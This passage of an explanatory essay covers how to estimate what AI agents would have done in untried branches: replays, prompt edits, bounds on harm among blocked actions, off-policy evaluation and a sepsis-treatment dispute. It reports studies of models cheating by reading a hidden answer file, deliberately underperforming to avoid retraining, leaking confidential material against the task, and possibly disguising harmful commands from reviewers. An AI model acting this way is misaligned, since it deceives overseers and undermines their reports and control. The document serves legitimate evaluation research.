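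This is a serious limit for safety work, because the failures that matter most may be rare. If an agent sabotages its task in one run out of 50, nearly every replay of a sabotaged run from the start will look fine, and a filter for stable failures will discard the case. Investigators should keep the unstable run and replay it many more times from several points.

### Changing the prompt

A tester can also change what the model reads. If the tester edits the opening prompt, there is little state to restore, and runs with the original prompt serve as the control. Aditya and Gerson used such edits in their 2026 case studies in model forensics, which investigates why a model did something suspicious. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt edits to test explanations of models' behavior, as a later section describes.

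In one case, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model disclosed this in the email, which Aditya and Gerson count as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something routine, the rate fell to 0%. They then put the material back and varied who would receive the email.

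| Recipient | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| Board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting recipients who had money at stake. The low rates for the reporter and the regulator count against the idea that it was trying to hold the company publicly accountable. But changing the recipient changes more than the financial stake. Telling a board about the company's own legal review is ordinary internal reporting, while mentioning it to a landlord would be odd. The table is therefore strong evidence that the recipient mattered, but it is weaker evidence about why.

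An edit can also mislead by adding one influence while removing another. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could cheat by reading the file that held the number. It cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented the task as a serious assessment, and in 56.5% when the prompt presented it as a casual game. The model's written reasoning showed that the casual version also made it more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate the effect of the assessment framing.

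An edit can also fail to change what the model understands. After reading that a score above 50% on an arithmetic test would lead to retraining instead of release, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Aditya and Gerson suspected that it had misunderstood what the user wanted. They added a sentence explaining that the goal was an accurate picture of its maximum ability, but the rate only fell to 34.9%. Their suspicion could still be right, because in many runs the model had read the added sentence and still reasoned that it was supposed to score low. More thorough edits brought the rate down to 4.2%.

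A small effect doesn't prove that a factor is irrelevant. Moving the surveillance company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the whistleblowing rate only from 65% to 59%. After Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons to object, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%.

The choice of decision point can matter more than any edit. Kimi K2.5 cheated on the number task in 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. So the claim that the model would probably not have cheated on another try holds for tries that start from the prompt, but not for those that start after that paragraph.

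Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe another problem with editing an agent's history in the middle of a run. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 10, and at step 20 an analyst removes the deletion from the transcript. The agent then continues with a transcript in which the file still exists, although it is gone from the disk. This combination could not have come about. To find out what would have happened without the deletion, the analyst has to go back to before step 10.

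### Running every option once

A single run can settle little about which action is best. Liu and colleagues built a dataset by running every kind of action at 1,036 decision points, and they repeated the labeling three times at 725 of those points. The action with the best outcome changed at 345 of the 725, almost half, even though the model ran at temperature 0.

Many single runs can still be useful together. Liu and colleagues used them to train a controller that sometimes overrides the agent's choice of action. To check that the controller's benefit was larger than random variation, they also ran the unmodified agent twice and compared the two runs. With one model, the two runs differed by 0.0068 in overall benchmark score, while the controller improved the score by 0.0344.

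That improvement depended on the controller handing control back to the agent once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. When the controller kept control for the whole task, it overrode 93% of decisions and the score fell by 0.0707. Each label in the dataset shows what happens when one decision is forced and the agent then behaves as usual. Overriding nearly every decision leads to a different branch, which nobody had run. The controller also increased critical errors (irreversible actions taken without the required authorization), so its higher score was not a gain in safety.

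### Replaying only a sample

Running two continuations for every decision soon becomes expensive. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, let a predictor guess the result for every decision, replay a random sample, and use the sample to correct the guesses. Their estimate for each decision is

estimate = *d* + (*S*/*q*) × (*D* − *d*)

Here *d* is the predicted result, *D* is the result of a replay, and *q* is the probability of choosing this decision for replay. *S* is 1 if the decision was chosen and 0 if it wasn't. The estimate for each decision is its prediction, plus a correction if the decision was chosen. The correction is larger for decisions that were less likely to be chosen, because it also has to account for similar decisions that nobody replayed.

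Suppose an analyst can replay only about 50 of the 200 blocked actions in the invented data set, using a safe copy of the environment. A predictor gives each of the 200 actions a probability of harm, and these add up to 40 expected harmful actions. The true number is 60. The analyst gives each action a one-in-four chance of being replayed, and 50 are chosen. The predicted probabilities for those 50 add up to 10, but 15 turn out to be harmful. Each replayed action represents four blocked actions, so the shortfall of 5 becomes 20, and the corrected total is 40 + 20 = 60.

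A poor predictor makes the corrected total less precise, but not too high or too low on average. If the predictor gave every action the same 20% chance of harm, the corrected total would be within about 23 of the true number in 95% of samples. If it gave the harmful actions a 50% chance and the harmless ones about 7%, it would still predict 40 in total, but the margin would shrink to about 13.

This holds only if the analyst fixes the predictions before seeing the replay results and records the true selection probabilities. If the analyst recorded a probability of one in two instead of the true one in four, the correction would be half as large and the total would be 50.

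In the invented data, each action is either harmful or not. Meng and colleagues had a harder problem because their outcomes vary from replay to replay, and no predictor can remove this variation. Their agent answers questions by searching and reading documents, and *D* is the difference in final score between one continuation after the agent's action and one after an alternative. They tested the method on 2,000 artificial decision points whose true values they could calculate. The typical error was 0.116 for the predictor alone and 0.067 with the correction. The 0.067 is an average over 256 repeats of the sampling, so a single round would be noisier.

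The replays were also easy to restore because the agent searched a fixed local collection of documents. The researchers checked 39,936 restorations and found no mismatches. They warn that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or a reliable imitation.

### When the rerun is not the missing branch

Even a well-run replay can answer the wrong question, for several reasons:

- The action may have effects that no one can undo. *ReplayRCA* could replay refunds and emails because its customers didn't exist. With real customers, the analyst has to use a copy of the system, and the result is only as good as the copy. A model that recognizes the copy as a test may also behave differently in it.
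- Other people may react, and a copy of the system doesn't include them.
- The model may have changed. Companies update the models they host, sometimes under the same name, and an analyst can freeze only a model whose weights are available. Small differences add up over a long run. Meng and colleagues show that if a new version chooses differently at most a share *ε* of the time at each of *L* remaining decisions, its success rate can differ by as much as 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*L*. With a 1% difference at each of 66 decisions, the average length of a failed run in *ReplayRCA*, that is up to 48 points.
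- The edit may have changed two things at once, as the casual version of the number game did.
- There may be too few runs to tell a real difference from luck.

The last problem is the easiest to fix, because an analyst can calculate the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request at rate *a* with the original prompt and rate *b* with the edited one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

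*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

runs with each prompt. For a rise from 30% to 50%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or 91 runs with each prompt.

| Change in rate | Runs needed with each prompt |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 59 |
| 30% to 50% | 91 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 |
| 30% to 40% | 354 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Five runs with each prompt are far too few to detect a change of 20 percentage points. If the true compliance rates were 30% and 50%, the prompt with the higher rate would produce more compliant runs only 64% of the time. Otherwise, the prompts would tie or the one with the lower rate would produce more.

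The formula assumes independent runs of a single task. If the claim covers many tasks, running a few of them hundreds of times won't be enough, because the effect of a change can differ a lot between tasks. A tester with a fixed budget will then usually learn more by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones.

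## What the records show without strong assumptions

When nobody can run the missing branch, an analyst has to work from the records. Suppose the company in the invented example is thinking of reviewing less and wants to know what share of the 1,000 actions would have caused harm if all had run. Of the 800 approved actions, 40 caused harm, so an estimate based only on those is 5%. The true share is 10% when the 200 blocked actions are included.

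### Where the missing five points come from

Let *s* be the share of actions that the reviewers blocked, *h* the harm rate among approved actions, and *g* the gap, meaning how much higher the harm rate would have been among blocked actions. The overall harm rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

overall rate = (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × (*h* + *g*) = *h* + *s* × *g*

The quick answer is *h* alone, so its bias is −*s* × *g*. In the invented data, the reviewers blocked 20% of the actions (*s*). Of the blocked actions, 30% would have caused harm, compared with 5% of the approved ones (*h*). The gap (*g*) is therefore 25 points, and the bias is −0.2 × 25, or −5 points.

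The quick answer is right only if the reviewers blocked nothing or the gap is zero. A zero gap means that blocked actions were no more dangerous than approved ones, so an analyst who reports 5% is in effect assuming that the reviewers had no skill.

The bias also makes an agent look safer under a stricter reviewer. The harm rate is 2.9% in reviewer A's log and 6.7% in reviewer B's, although the agent proposed equally harmful actions to both.

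### Why more logs don't help

Suppose the company collects 100,000 actions instead of 1,000, with the same agent and reviewers. About 80,000 will be approved, and 4,000 of those will cause harm, so the quick answer will still be 5%. The 95% confidence interval will narrow from between 3.5% and 6.5% to between 4.85% and 5.15%, which makes the answer look more certain even though neither interval contains the true 10%.

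Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows, while an identification problem remains however large the sample gets. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The overall harm rate isn't identified from the logs alone, because every new batch of actions includes more blocked ones.

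This has misled people even when they had very large samples. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey on Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A survey of that size can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

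### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can still say something without assuming anything about the blocked actions. At one extreme, none of the 200 would have caused harm, and the total is the 40 harmful actions in the records. At the other extreme, all 200 would have, and the total is 240. The overall rate must therefore lie between 4% and 24%. In general:

(1 − *s*) × *h* ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s*

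These are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of such methods, calls them worst-case bounds because they use no assumptions and so give the widest possible range. The distance between them is always *s*, the share of actions blocked. The reviewers blocked 20%, so the range is 20 points wide.

A claim about only these 1,000 actions has no sampling error, yet the range is still 20 points wide. If the actions are a random sample of the agent's work, each end of the range also has some sampling error, and more data would reduce only that error.

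| | 1,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, with 95% interval | 3.5% to 6.5% | 4.85% to 5.15% |
| Worst-case bounds | 4% to 24% | 4% to 24% |
| Worst-case bounds, with sampling error at each end | 2.8% to 26.6% | 3.9% to 24.3% |

Election polls show how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about missing data. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a national poll from the summer of 2024. Pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of about 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski assumed nothing about the people who didn't respond, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents would not reduce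 that margin if the response rate stayed the same.

Pollsters usually try to correct for nonresponse by weighting their respondents by traits such as age and education. Dominitz and Manski show that this doesn't narrow the worst-case range unless the pollster also assumes something about the nonrespondents in each group. Likewise, sorting an agent's actions into types doesn't narrow the range by itself, because 200 actions still have no outcome. Sorting helps once the analyst can assume something about one of the types. For example, if 50 of the blocked actions would only have read a public web page, and the analyst assumes that this is harmless, the upper bound falls from 24% to 19%.

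The worst-case bounds of 4% and 24% rule out any claim that fewer than 4% or more than 24% of the actions were harmful. Any narrower range depends partly on assumptions, which the analyst should have to state. People usually criticize worst-case bounds as too wide to use, and the criticism is often fair. According to Manski, the statistician Cochran explored a similar idea for surveys with two colleagues in 1954, but by 1977 he had decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

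The range is much narrower when reviewers block little. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of permission prompts, so a worst-case range for their commands would be three percentage points wide. Even that may be too wide if harm is rare. If one approved command in 1,000 did damage, the overall rate would be between 0.1% and 3.1%, with the upper bound more than 30 times the lower.

### Limiting the gap

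To get a narrower range, the analyst has to assume a limit on how much the blocked actions differ from the allowed ones. They differ partly because of hidden confounding, meaning that a factor missing from the records affected both the decision and the outcome. For instance, a reviewer may have remembered that the customer had no backups. The invented logs don't record what each action was, so everything the reviewers noticed about it counts as hidden.

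Suppose the analyst assumes that blocked actions are at least as harmful as approved ones, and at most 20 points more harmful. The formula *h* + *s* × *g* then gives a range from 5% to 9% (5% + 0.2 × 20 points). This range is much narrower than 4% to 24%, but it excludes the true rate of 10% because the real gap is 25 points.

The analyst could not have learned from the logs that a limit of 20 points was too low, because the records fit a gap of 25 points exactly as well as one of 20. The analyst therefore has to argue for the limit from outside knowledge. A limit of 20 may have seemed generous, since it lets blocked actions be five times as harmful as approved ones.

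The other assumption, that blocked actions are at least as harmful as approved ones, seems safe if the reviewer has any skill. But it could fail if the agent is hiding what it does, because the reviewer might then block clumsy but harmless commands and approve harmful ones that the agent has made to look routine.

| Assumption about blocked actions | Range for the overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 24% |
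| At least as harmful as approved actions | 5% to 24% |
| At least as harmful, and at most 20 points more | 5% to 9% |
| At least as harmful, and at most twice as harmful | 5% to 6% |
| Exactly as harmful | 5% |

Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. The last three ranges in the table all miss the true rate. Manski recommends starting with assumptions that nearly everyone would accept, then showing what each stronger one adds, so that readers can stop where they no longer agree.

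An analyst can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose the company will relax its reviews only if the overall harm rate is below 8%. The break-even gap is the one at which the rate reaches this threshold:

break-even gap = (threshold − *h*) / *s* = (8 − 5) / 0.2 = 15 points

The overall harm rate exceeds 8% if the rate for blocked actions is more than 15 percentage points higher than the rate for approved ones, which means that more than 40 of the 200 blocked actions would have caused harm. People in the company who disagree about the exact gap may still agree on whether it exceeds 15 points, but they can't determine this from the logs.

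### Limits that vary from case to case

A single limit for all actions is crude, because a blocked deletion and a blocked web search don't carry the same risk. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set a separate limit for each combination of recorded features. Their main example is lending, where the gap is the difference in default rates between unfunded and funded applications with the same recorded features. The analyst chooses a lowest and a highest value for the gap, and the formula above gives bounds for each kind of applicant. Setting both values to zero assumes there is no hidden confounding, while setting them as far apart as possible gives the worst-case bounds.

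The analyst can set the values as multiples of the observed rate, for example by assuming that unfunded applicants are at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, and at most *k* times as likely. Another option is to use a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as whether a refused applicant later defaulted on a credit card. For an agent, a dry run that lists the files a blocked command would have deleted could serve a similar purpose.

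With many recorded features, few applications look exactly alike, so the rates have to come from fitted models. To estimate the upper bound, Rambachan and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Split the applications into two halves. Use the first half to fit one model for *m*, the probability that a funded loan defaults, and another for *p*, the probability that an application gets funding.
2. Give each application in the second half a stand-in value. For an unfunded application, this is *k* × *m*. For a funded one, it is *m* + *w* × (*Y* − *m*), where *Y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and *w* = [1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)] / *p*.
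3. Fit a third model that predicts the stand-in values from the recorded features. Its predictions are the estimated upper bounds.

Suppose, for example, that applications have a predicted default rate of 2% and a one-in-three chance of funding, and that *k* is 2. Each unfunded application gets the value 0.04. The weight *w* is 5, so a funded loan gets −0.08 if the borrower repaid it and 4.92 if the borrower defaulted. These two values fall outside the range of a probability, but only the average matters. If 2% of the funded loans default, as predicted, the funded applications average 0.02 and all the applications together average 0.033, so the upper bound is 3.3%.

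The term *w* × (*Y* − *m*) corrects the models' mistakes, much as Meng and colleagues used a sample of replays to correct their predictor. With it, the extra error from fitting the two models depends on the product of their errors, so it is small if both models are fairly good. In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the method's error was 1.9% larger than if the researchers had known the true *m* and *p*. A simpler method without the correction had an error 18.4% larger. The correction does not address hidden confounding, and the analyst still has to choose *k*.

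### What changed for a bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third ended in a funded loan, meaning the bank approved the application and the applicant accepted the terms. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones.

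They first compared an ordinary credit score, trained only on funded loans, with one based on the upper bound for *k* = 2. If a bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching scores would reverse its decision on 10.1% of all applications. The ranking changes because the upper bound rises most for people the bank rarely funds. For example, two applicants may both have a predicted default rate of 2%, but the upper bound is 2.4% if similar people get funding 80% of the time and 3.8% if they get it 10% of the time.

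The researchers then tested an existing kind of score, which reached 0.637 on the ranking scale, where 0.5 is guessing, assuming no hidden confounding. With *k* = 1.5, the result could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The score is therefore better than guessing under either assumption, though possibly only slightly.

The fairness result held under weaker assumptions. Among funded loans, the reported mean square error of the score's predictions was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest, so the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only at *k* = 1.69, a break-even value like the 15-point gap in the invented data. Someone who thinks the difference would disappear across all applicants has to argue that unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

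Whether 1.69 is large depends on why people went without a loan. If the bank turned them down because of something worrying in an interview, a higher ratio seems possible. But Rambachan and colleagues also mention applicants who had an offer from another bank. They may well have been safer borrowers than those who accepted, in which case the lower limit is wrong for them.

The multiples that seem reasonable for loans can't simply be applied to AI agents. In the invented data, blocked actions are six times as harmful as approved ones, and even *k* = 3 would give an upper bound of only 7%. The better a reviewer is at spotting danger, the larger this ratio becomes, so *k* has to be larger too.

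### Limiting the odds of approval instead

Many studies limit how much a hidden factor can affect the decision, rather than the outcome. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) uses a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. Under this model, among cases with the same recorded features, knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of selection by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

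The two kinds of limit are closely related. In the invented data, the odds of approval were 4 to 1 overall (800 to 200) and 2 to 3 for harmful actions (40 to 60), a sixfold difference. Blocked actions were also six times as likely to be harmful as approved ones. By Bayes' rule, these two ratios are always equal. Rambachan and colleagues use this to show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a limit of Λ on the odds implies that the harm rate among blocked cases is at most Λ times the rate among approved ones. The reverse is only partly true, because a limit on harm rates restricts the odds for harmful cases but not for harmless ones.

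They prefer limits on outcomes because it is hard to say how an unknown factor influenced people's past decisions, especially when a loan depends on both a bank and an applicant. That is a good reason in lending, but a company with AI agents can get some evidence about the odds by testing its reviewers with planted commands, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous commands at odds of about 6 to 1, while ordinary users approved prompts at about 32 to 1, a factor of about 5. This is only a rough guide, because the testers and users were different people and real dangers may be harder to spot than planted ones. It suggests that a limit of 2 would be too tight, even for reviewers who miss most of what they should catch.

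### Defending a limit

Choosing a plausible limit is the main difficulty in this kind of analysis, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) acknowledges. Analysts commonly measure how much a recorded factor matters and argue that the hidden factors matter no more than that, or no more than some multiple of it. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the multiple into the method, stating the limit on hidden confounding relative to measured confounding.

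Suppose the invented logs also showed whether each action touched live customer data:

| | Touched live data | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Approved and caused harm | 28 (14%) | 12 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| Blocked | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If blocked actions were as harmful as approved ones of the same kind, 14% of the 150 and 2% of the 50 would have caused harm. That is 22 of the 200, or 11%, so the recorded factor, kind of action, alone explains a 6-point gap between blocked and approved actions. If hidden factors add at most another 6 points, the gap is at most 12 points and the overall rate is at most 7.4%, below the company's 8% threshold. The overall rate reaches 8% if hidden factors add 9 points, 1.5 times as much as the recorded factor. They actually add 19 points, more than three times as much as the recorded factor.

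An analyst who thought the recorded factor was the most important one would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that measuring recorded factors doesn't limit the hidden ones unless the analyst also makes the strong assumption that the two are alike. That assumption is doubtful for reviewers, because they are often alarmed by something specific to the situation that no log records.

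The comparison is more convincing when the analyst knows how the reviewers work and can name the hidden factors that might matter. It should also cover both the outcome and selection, because a hidden factor has to be related to both to cause bias. A reviewer's bad mood might lead to many blocks, but it would not cause bias because it is unrelated to how dangerous the commands are. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) measures separately how strongly a recorded factor predicts the outcome and how strongly it predicts selection.

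Direct evidence about blocked actions is better where the company can get it. The earlier replay of 50 blocked actions, 15 of them harmful, would put the gap at 25 points, plus or minus about 11, enough to reject a limit of 10 points but not one of 20. Comparing strict and lenient reviewers can also narrow the range, as described in a later section.

When the reviewer is a program and the logs contain everything it received, the analyst can rule out hidden confounding, because no unrecorded factor can have influenced the program's decisions. The analyst would then compare blocked actions with approved ones that had the same input. But if the program always gives the same ruling on the same input, the records contain no such pairs.

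## Estimating an untried policy from logged decisions

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, so an agent and its planned replacement are two policies. Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. This is often easier than estimating what would have followed from blocked actions, whose outcomes are missing from every log. The old agent has usually taken some of the actions the new one would take, so the logs contain their outcomes, but in proportions that reflect the old agent's choices rather than the new one's.

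### Four estimates from one log

In a new invented example, separate from the 1,000 reviewed actions, an agent can act on a request directly or ask the user a question first. In 1,000 logged tasks, it acted directly 200 times and succeeded in 120 of them (60%). It asked first 800 times and succeeded in 640 (80%). We want to estimate how often a new version would succeed if it acted directly in 60% of tasks.

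The logged average is 0.76, but that is the old version's success rate. Inverse propensity weighting corrects the proportions. The propensity is the probability with which the recorded policy took the action it took, and each logged task gets the weight

*w* = probability of the logged action under the new policy / its propensity

The new version acts directly three times as often as the old one (0.6/0.2), so each direct task has a weight of 3. It asks half as often (0.4/0.8), so each of the other tasks has a weight of 0.5. With *Y* as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate is

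weighted estimate = sum of *w* × *Y* / *n* = (3 × 120 + 0.5 × 640) / 1,000 = 0.68

This estimate varies with the luck of the draw. Suppose the old agent had happened to act directly 220 times instead of 200, with the same success rates. The weighted estimate would be 0.708, partly because the weights would add up to 1,050 instead of 1,000. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights:

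self-normalised estimate = sum of *w* × *Y* / sum of *w*

In the unlucky sample, the self-normalised estimate is 708/1,050, or 0.674, which is much closer to 0.68. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. With 1,000 logged tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points for the plain estimate and 4.3 for the self-normalised one. A live test of the new version on 1,000 tasks would have a margin of about 2.9 points.

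A different approach is to predict outcomes instead of reweighting them. An outcome model *m* gives the expected result of each action in each situation, and the analyst averages its predictions using the new policy's probabilities:

outcome-model estimate = average over tasks of [sum over actions of new probability × *m*]

This estimate is right if the model is right about the actions the new policy takes. If the model correctly puts asking at 80% but wrongly puts direct action at 50%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. A larger log won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

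The doubly robust estimate uses the logged outcomes to correct the model:

doubly robust estimate = outcome-model estimate + sum of *w* × (*Y* − *m*) / *n*

The 200 direct tasks succeeded 10 percentage points more often than the model predicted. At a weight of 3 each, they add 0.06 (3 × 200 × 0.1 / 1,000), which brings the estimate back to 0.68.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the propensities or the model to be correct. With correct propensities, the correction removes the model's error on average, and with a correct model, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. When both are wrong, the estimate usually is too. If the log had recorded the propensity of direct action as 0.3 instead of 0.2, the weight would be 2, the correction only 0.04, and the estimate 0.66.

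### What the logs have to contain

All four estimates depend on the usual conditions set out in *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), including overlap and the absence of hidden confounding. Overlap means that, in every situation, the old policy sometimes takes each action that the new one would take. The new policy can drop actions that the old one used.

Suppose the old agent in the example had never acted directly. The new version asks on 40% of its tasks, and asking would still succeed 80% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to its success rate. The other 60% of its tasks could all fail or all succeed, so the logs establish only that the rate is between 0.32 and 0.92, even though the formulas still return single numbers.

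| Method | Old agent acted directly in 20% of tasks | Old agent never acted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Outcome model that puts direct action at 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Doubly robust, with the same model | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| What the data establish | 0.68 | 0.32 to 0.92 |

Each number in the last column depends on an unstated assumption about direct actions. Plain weighting treats them all as failures, while self-normalised weighting treats them as exactly as successful as asking. The doubly robust estimate relies on the model's prediction because the log contains no direct actions to correct it. An analyst can detect this problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is only 0.4 here. Self-normalised weighting conceals the discrepancy because it rescales the weights.

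### Long tasks use up the data

Most agents make many decisions before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. The weight of a whole task is then the product of the weights of its decisions, and this product quickly becomes very large or close to zero as the number of decisions grows.

A common measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted tasks that would be as informative as the log. It is about the number of logged tasks divided by the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so 1,000 one-decision tasks are about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones. If each task has several independent decisions of this kind, the average squared weight doubles with each additional decision.

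| Decisions per task | Average squared weight | Effective sample from 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

If each task involves ten decisions, the new version would act directly six or more times in 63% of its tasks. Only about 6 of the 1,000 logged tasks have that many direct actions, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how those few turned out.

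The problem is worse for real agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of language-model agents on four benchmarks. The weights of whole tasks spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate was about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that should lie between 0 and 1. Self-normalising the weights prevents such values, but the estimate may then depend almost entirely on a single logged task.

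An analyst can reduce the problem by evaluating a new version that behaves more like the old one. If the new version acted directly 30% of the time instead of 60%, ten decisions would still leave an effective sample of about 545. If it differed from the old version at only one decision, the weights at the other nine would be 1 and would not reduce the effective sample. When results arrive during the task, the analyst can also weight each result by only the decisions that came before it. This helps little if the only result is success or failure at the end.

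### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Intensive-care researchers have argued about what such estimates can show. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program learned from hospital records how to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-run result. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the program on past patients' records with self-normalised weighting.

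The same year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar policy and examined how such evaluations go wrong. The group included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Their policy picked one of 25 dose combinations every four hours, and the outcome was whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The policy always chose a single action, so a patient got a weight of zero if their doctors had chosen differently even once. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients kept a weight above zero. These patients were also atypical, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients.

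A policy of never giving either treatment looked better than all the others, including the doctors' own, because the only patients whose records matched it were those left untreated, who tend not to be very ill. The model-based estimate also failed, giving the learned policy a score of about 70 on a scale where about 50 meant no deaths at all.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter and colleagues, 2019) raised the no-treatment result against the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that weighting keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates a no-drug policy, but denied that this explained their result. They argued that a program driven by a bias toward untreated patients would mostly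 have recommended no drugs, whereas theirs recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to fairly common choices, and in 513 of its 750 patient states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. A simulation built from their data predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual rate of 22.5%.

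The first point is fair, as the program clearly didn't just learn to withhold treatment, but that doesn't show that the patients who happened to match its advice were typical in other ways. The 5% figure concerns single decisions, while the evaluation needs whole sequences. Even if the doctors and the program had an independent 50% chance of agreeing at each step, only one 13-step stay in 8,192 would match throughout. The simulation's accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns the policy that produced the data, while the evaluation depends on how well the simulation predicts deaths under a policy that nobody followed.

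Komorowski and colleagues wrote that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, and that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment. So the two sides disagreed less about using it on patients than about how much weight the retrospective result deserved. Small effective sample sizes remain common. In *Smart Imitator*, a later comparison of learned sepsis policies, they ranged from 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy.

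Hidden confounding is a separate problem that a larger sample doesn't fix. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, reviewed a 2025 study of when to start the drug vasopressin. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, the study projected that following its model would cut the odds of death by 19%. Randomized trials of this class of drugs had found a reduction in the risk of death of about 5%, with an interval that included no effect. Both results could be right, because the trials tested the drugs and not the model's timing of them. But according to Murray and colleagues, a hidden factor associated with both treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46 could explain away the projected benefit. The records lacked several plausible candidates, including whether the patient had received suitable antibiotics. Murray and colleagues regard the method as a way to generate hypotheses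 for a prospective study.

An average can also hide worse results in an important subgroup. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated another sepsis model on 6,928 patients. By weighted estimate, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' overall (95% interval, 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that combined survival with changes in severity. For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors' (interval, −6.24 to 1.38). The model may not have been worse than the doctors for these patients, but it did significantly worse for them than for other patients.

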